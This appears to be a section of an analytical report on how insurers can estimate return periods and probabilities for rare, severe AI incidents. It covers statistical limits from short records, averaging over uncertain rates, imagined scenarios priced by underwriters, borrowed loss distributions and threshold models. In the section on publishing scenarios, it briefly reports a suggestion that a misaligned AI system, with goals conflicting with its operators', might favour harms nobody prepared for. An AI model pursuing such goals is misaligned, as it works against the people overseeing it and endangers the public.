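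The published statement needs a start date, a horizon, a size of loss and the assumed growth. For the constructed example, it might read: "There is a 24% chance of at least one AI incident with losses above $1bn in the five years from 1 January 2027, if the rate starts at one in 60 years and grows by 50% a year." Since no study has measured growth in the rate of incidents that large, the analyst should also give the chance if the rate does not grow (8%) and if it doubles every year (53%).

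Growth matters much less to an insurer that sets new prices every January, because the chance for the coming year is between 1.5% and 2.4% in every row of the table. The insurer's main problem is knowing whether the starting rate is one in 60 years.

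## What a few years of data can support

If billion-dollar AI incidents happen once every 60 years on average, a five-year record has a 92% chance of containing none. That chance is 85% if they happen once every 30 years and 98% if they happen once every 300 years. Five years without such an incident therefore do little to help an insurer choose between these rates. Any return period much longer than the record has to come from a curve fitted to smaller losses, or from a judgement about events that have never happened.

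### How short records mislead

Climate scientists can test how well short records work by simulating long ones. In *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, Patel and Schneider (2025) simulated about 250 years on a planet covered entirely by ocean. The climate there is the same at every longitude and in both hemispheres, so they could join records from widely separated places into one series of 12,896 years. They fitted a GEV curve to the whole series and treated it as correct. They then split the series into records of 10, 30 or 100 years and fitted a curve to each.

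For the heaviest daily rainfall at about 40° latitude, ten-year records typically underestimated the levels for any return period beyond about ten years. The estimates also varied between records, with the middle half spanning 13.0mm for the 100-year level and 28.6mm for the 1,000-year level. The span for the 1,000-year level fell to 12.8mm with 30-year records and 6.8mm with 100-year records. The typical estimate from a 30-year record was nearly unbiased, but an estimate from a single record of 30 or even 50 years could still be wrong by 20%.

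Having many short records did not remove the bias, since the median of all the ten-year estimates was still too low. Similarly, trying to make up for a short AI record by fitting a separate curve to each industry's five years of data and averaging the results would keep the bias of a five-year record. Pooling the individual losses into one dataset would work better, as it did for the simulated planet, but only if the industries share a severity distribution and their losses are independent.

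The study's abstract reports that short records lead to underestimates, but in the detailed results the direction of the error depends on the sign of the shape parameter ξ. When ξ is negative, the estimates are too low because short records seldom include a value near the upper limit. When ξ is positive, the estimates tend to be slightly too high. In a more realistic simulation of the Earth, ten-year records from parts of the tropics gave large overestimates, and Patel and Schneider warn that such records can produce estimates of ξ above 4. With ξ at 4, making the return period ten times longer raises the return level by a factor of about 10,000.

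They recommend judging the method only where ξ is below 0.5, which excludes the constructed example, where ξ is 0.8. One reason they give is that maximum likelihood breaks down above 0.5. They seem to have confused the sign, because the standard large-sample theory fails when ξ is below −0.5. Their other reason is sound. At high values of ξ, return levels are so sensitive to ξ that their estimates can be badly biased even when the typical estimate of ξ is right.

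No comparable AI record is as long as the shortest that Patel and Schneider tested. Trout and colleagues' index of incidents per unit of use covers three years, and the public databases don't record losses in dollars. Even a perfect five-year list of the incidents in the constructed example would contain only five annual maxima, which is hardly enough to fit a curve with three parameters. It would also contain about 20 incidents above $10m, roughly the minimum for a threshold fit. By the usual large-sample formulas, only half of all such lists would yield an estimate of the 100-year incident between about $0.5bn and $4.9bn, when the correct figure is $1.5bn. With 20 years of data, that range would narrow to $0.8bn to $2.7bn. The formulas are rough for so few losses.

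Patel and Schneider suggest using prior knowledge to pull extreme estimates of ξ toward zero, or trying a range of plausible values. Meteorologists have some idea of which values are plausible for rain, but nobody has similar knowledge about AI losses. In the constructed example, pulling ξ from 0.8 to 0.5 would cut the 100-year level by about three quarters.

### Five years without a severe incident

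A record with no severe incidents can still rule out high rates. If severe incidents follow a Poisson process with a rate of λ, the chance of none in five years is exp(−5λ). This equals 5% when

λ = −ln(0.05)/5 = 3.0/5 = 0.6 a year.

If billion-dollar incidents occurred at a rate above 0.6 a year, the chance of seeing none in five years would be less than one in 20, so statisticians call 0.6 the 95% upper limit. Langbein's formula converts this rate into a return period of 1/(1 − exp(−0.6)), or 2.2 years. After five years without a billion-dollar incident, we therefore can't rule out from the record alone that one happens about every other year.

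| Years without a severe incident | 95% upper limit on the rate, per year | Shortest return period still compatible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.2 years |
| 20 | 0.15 | 7.2 years |
| 100 | 0.03 | 34 years |
| 300 | 0.01 | 101 years |

To show with 95% confidence that an incident is at least a 100-year event, an analyst would need about 300 years without one.

The upper limit should not be read as an estimate of the rate, because it can be far too high. In the constructed example, the true rate of billion-dollar incidents is one in 60 years, and the limit of 0.6 a year is 36 times higher. The limit also does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.6, because that probability depends on what the analyst believed before seeing the data. The record sets no lower limit on the rate, so the return period could be 2.2 years, 2,000 years or infinite.

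One severe incident in the five years would add a lower limit, but the range would still be very wide, with a 90% confidence interval for the return period of 1.6 to 98 years.

These limits assume a constant rate. If the rate had been growing by 50% a year, most of the expected incidents would fall late in the record, and the upper limit on the rate at the end of the five years would be 1.4 a year instead of 0.6. If each flaw causes four severe incidents, five years without a severe incident limit the rate of flaws to 0.6 a year and the rate of incidents to 2.4. If the list misses half of all severe incidents, the limit doubles.

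An insurer can pool years of data across companies if losses strike the companies independently. If 1,000 policyholders each had five years without a severe loss, that would be 5,000 company-years, and the upper limit on the loss rate for one company would be about one every 1,700 years. But for losses caused by a flaw in a model that all 1,000 companies use, the 5,000 company-years amount to little more than five years' experience of one model.

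### Averaging over uncertain rates

An analyst who can't determine the rate can still give odds for next year by averaging the probabilities that the candidate rates imply. Suppose the rate of severe incidents is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001 a year. The annual probabilities are 9.5% and 0.1%, which average 4.8%, or one in 21. The corresponding return periods are about 10.5 and 1,000.5 years, which average just over 505 years.

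The probabilities are the right thing to average because each possible rate contributes to next year's risk in proportion to the chance of a severe incident at that rate. If 1,000 insurers were in this position, with 500 facing each rate, about 48 of those facing the higher rate would have a severe incident next year, and probably none or one of those facing the lower rate. The total is about 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%.

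The 505 years is the mean wait for the first bad year if the rate, whichever it is, never changes. Most of that mean comes from the very long waits under the harmless possibility, even though most of next year's risk comes from the dangerous one. The median wait is only 34 years. An insurer that took 505 years to mean an annual chance of one in 505 would set aside about $2m a year for a $1bn loss, when the expected cost next year is $48m.

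The 4.8% chance applies to a single year and can't be compounded over several. Averaging the 50-year probabilities for the two possible rates gives a 52% chance of at least one severe incident in 50 years, whereas compounding 4.8% would give 91%. The years aren't independent when the rate is unknown, because each quiet year makes the lower rate a little more likely. Five quiet years would reduce the next year's chance from 4.8% to only 3.7%, while one year with a severe incident would raise it to 9.4%.

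Uncertainty about the shape of the tail should be handled the same way. In the constructed example, shapes of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 gave return periods of about 638, 60 and 25 years for a $1bn incident. If the three shapes are equally likely, the chance of such an incident next year is 1.9%, or one in 52, whereas the average of the return periods is 241 years. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) applies this idea to climate losses. It uses Bayesian methods to average over all plausible scales and shapes, which gives a single distribution for the next loss above a high threshold.

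Someone still has to supply the candidates and their weights, and five years of data will hardly correct a bad choice.

### Harms with no precedent

Everything so far assumes that future losses will resemble past ones in kind. Carpenter and colleagues challenge that assumption by warning about events that no one has imagined. They use Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst possible.

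A generalised Pareto curve with a positive ξ avoids the simplest form of this mistake, because it gives some probability to losses of any size. But it only describes losses from the distribution that produced the recorded ones. If the record contains only frauds and software failures, the curve describes very large frauds and software failures and gives no information about an engineered pathogen. Suppose that known kinds of incident exceed $1bn once every 60 years and unknown kinds would do so once every 100. The combined rate is 1/60 + 1/100 a year, or one every 37.5 years, but even a perfect fit to the known losses would give a return period of 60 years.

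The worst incidents may also be getting more severe, as Trout and colleagues suspect. They contrast an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit over false statements by Google's AI search feature, which allegedly cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. This is weak evidence of a heavier tail, because record losses rise as a list gets longer even if the underlying risk stays the same. In the constructed example, the median size of the largest incident so far is $48m after one year and about $150m after four.

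### Scenarios priced by underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a method for estimating unprecedented risks, which they call dark speculation. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed account of a catastrophe that has not happened. The account should name the actors, their actions and the order of events, and include at least one step that someone could have prevented. A separate group of underwriters tracks real incidents and estimates how likely the imagined event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events, publishes them with the story, and repeats the process with a new story.

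In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars. No loss record could give an insurer a useful rate for such an attack. After five years without one, the observed rate would be zero and the statistical upper limit would be 0.6 a year. Underwriters could at least ask how many people want to do this, what skills and equipment they would still lack even with the model's help, and who might notice. A written scenario may also show where to intervene, for example by monitoring purchases of particular materials.

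The model behind the proposal gives a formula for what analysts miss if they don't speculate. If they have a chance π of considering an imagined risk anyway, they omit on average

(1 − π) × rate × mean loss

from their estimate of annual losses. For a $2bn event with a rate of one in 100 years and a π of 25%, that is $15m a year.

However, the formula measures the gap from the underwriters' estimate, not from the true value. If the correct rate were one in 10,000 years, the speculative estimate of $20m a year would be 100 times too high, and the analyst who ignored the scenario would be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can't be checked against reality without an actual catastrophe. They allow for errors in the loss estimates, but assume these average zero. Their formulas for the uncertainty of the estimate also require losses to have a finite variance,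 and the losses in the constructed example do not.

They are concerned that frightening stories will inflate the estimates, so they propose separating the people who write the scenarios from the underwriters, who can then give an alarming scenario a probability close to zero. This works in their model because they assume that underwriters make smaller errors when the imagined calamity is larger. It's not obvious why that would be true of the largest calamities, with which underwriters have the least experience.

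The existing precedent for the method is a US Treasury exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The Treasury does not ask them for the probability of the attack, which is needed to calculate a return period.

A scenario as detailed as a bomb with a stated weight of explosive going off on a named street corner at 11am on a given Tuesday has almost no chance of happening exactly as described, so it has to stand for a whole class of similar attacks. These classes must not overlap. If underwriters gave each of ten scenarios for AI-assisted attacks on power grids a one-in-1,000 annual chance, the total would be about one in 100 when the scenarios described different events, but one in 1,000 when they were ten versions of the same event.

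Publishing the scenarios may also change the risk, because malicious people could learn from them. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of its operators, might favour harms that nobody had prepared for. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, which would make the estimates harder for outsiders to check.

### Borrowed loss distributions

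An analyst can borrow figures from a risk with a longer history instead of asking experts to imagine an event. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) calls these substitutes lookalike distributions and describes two ways to use them.

In the first approach, the analyst takes a distribution that fits a similar process without AI, such as the time conventional machinery takes to pick goods in a warehouse. The AI version follows the same distribution most of the time, but with a small probability ε it draws from a much heavier-tailed one, such as a generalised Pareto with shape parameter ξ. Experts choose ε and ξ, and the analyst revises both as AI data arrive. In the second approach, the analyst starts by giving the AI version exactly the same distribution as the older process, then refits it to new data, tests the fit, and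 switches to a heavier-tailed family if the fit is poor.

To combine several stages of a process, Perrier links their distributions so that a failure in one can affect the next, and simulates the total many times with no AI, some AI and AI throughout. In an invented logistics chain of forecasting, picking and delivery, one version of the model gave these results:

| | No AI | AI at every stage |
|---|---|---|
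| Mean total cost or delay | 12.97 | 11.83 |
| Chance of a total above 30 | 17% | 5% |
| Average of the worst 5% of totals | 50.45 | 63.09 |

The average total fell, but the most extreme totals got worse. A return period for totals above 30 would have shown only an improvement. Perrier assumed that the AI stages have rare extreme failures, so the result illustrates the method and is not evidence about AI. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the mean while making the tail heavier, but in the second version of the same model the mean rises from 39.57 to 43.94.

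Borrowing data from earlier losses is attractive because ordinary AI losses probably resemble them. An AI agent that deletes a customer's database causes much the same damage as an engineer who does it by mistake. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* relies on this resemblance. It takes the dollar scale of its losses from 31 public cases and checks its categories against 10,037 recorded security incidents. Experts accepted 295 of 300 sampled loss labels unchanged, but according to the paper, this supports only the labelling, not the size of the losses.

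The resemblance between AI incidents and an older risk is least reliable in the tail, which determines long return periods. Suppose an analyst uses the incident rate and scale from the constructed example but takes a shape of 0.5 from an older risk. A $1bn incident then happens once every 638 years on average. If 2% of incidents instead come from a tail with a shape of 1, the average interval falls to 428 years, and if 10% do, it falls to 185 years.

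These cases would be hard to tell apart with five years of data. If ε is 2%, there is a 67% chance that none of 20 incidents comes from the heavier tail. Even if some did, they would be hard to recognise, because the median incident is $20m in the heavier tail and $18m in the ordinary one. Refitting corrects the estimate of the typical loss first and the estimates of extreme losses last, so for many years the return period would mostly reflect the experts' initial choice of ε and ξ.

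### Sudden jumps past a threshold

Borrowed and fitted curves both assume that large losses are related to small ones. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers systems for which this is false. In these systems, some quantity α, perhaps the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on a model, varies at random. The system is stable and the loss is zero until α passes a critical value, after which the system moves to a different state and the loss can be very large.

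An analyst using this model would identify α and its critical value, estimate how α varies, and work out how the loss depends on how far α exceeds the critical value. If an excess of η(y) produces a loss of y, then the chance of a loss above y is the chance that α exceeds the critical value by more than η(y).

This approach is appealing because it could give a warning before any loss occurs. If α had a 2% chance of crossing the threshold each year, the return period would be 50 years, and 90% of five-year records would contain no losses. Someone measuring α could still see how close the system had come to the threshold.

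The mathematics has gaps, however. In Perrier's theorem, η(y) shrinks toward zero as y grows, which would make exceeding a large loss at least as likely as exceeding a smaller one. That is impossible. Later in the same proof, η(y) grows with y, which makes sense but leads to a different conclusion. The loss then gets its tail from α, so a threshold alone doesn't create a heavy tail. If the loss is proportional to the overshoot, it has the same ξ as α, and if α has a firm upper limit, so does the loss. In Perrier's main example, the new state also grows continuously from zero, as the square root of the overshoot, so a system just past the threshold would suffer a small loss rather than a sudden catastrophe.

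The practical objection is more serious. Perrier offers no data and accepts that what α represents is still open to debate, so nobody can monitor it yet. Some candidates for α would not suit a return period anyway. Training compute, for example, has mostly risen instead of fluctuating around a level, so it would cross a critical value once and stay above it, and the useful forecast would be the date of that crossing.

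### The case for publishing no return period

A precise figure can have little support. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) simulates 1,000 years of losses from a corrupted ranking algorithm, using assumed minimum, likely and maximum values. The average annual loss is $55,884, and one year in ten exceeds $87,879. The paper then discards the lowest and highest tenths of the results, including the extreme years that a return period is supposed to describe. From the rest, it reports a "worst annual loss" of $81,589 at 95% confidence. Because the 95% applies only to the middle four fifths of the simulated years, about 14% of all the years are worse. The return period is therefore about seven years, not the 20 that a reader would probably assume.

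One alternative is to publish a loss without a probability. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calls this a stressed loss, meaning the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible, with its assumptions listed. The purpose is to find out whether an organisation could survive that loss. The scenarios should include the failure of a component that many systems share, and the test is needed even when the expected loss is low. The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism.

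It may be better not to offer ordinary insurance for some systems yet. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* restricts its pricing method to agents with defined tasks and limited permissions. Because agents that set their own goals or improve themselves have no comparable histories, it recommends delaying cover for them until their roles are narrower, losses are explicitly capped or public arrangements are in place.

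However, an insurer that has sold a policy has already assumed some probability of AI losses. If the policy covers those losses without naming them, the insurer has set the premium as if their probability were zero. Trout and colleagues point out that, for the same expected loss, more variable losses require much more capital, so somebody has to judge how bad the worst losses could be. Publishing an estimate also lets other people dispute it.

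The two positions suit different losses, so they conflict less than they seem to. For kinds of incident that have happened often, an analyst can defend a probability for the next year or the next five, with the range the data allow. For harms with no precedent, it is more honest to publish a stressed loss. An insurer that still needs a premium can state its assumed probability alongside the premium, such as one in 21 from two equally likely rates, and show how the premium changes if the higher rate is ruled out.
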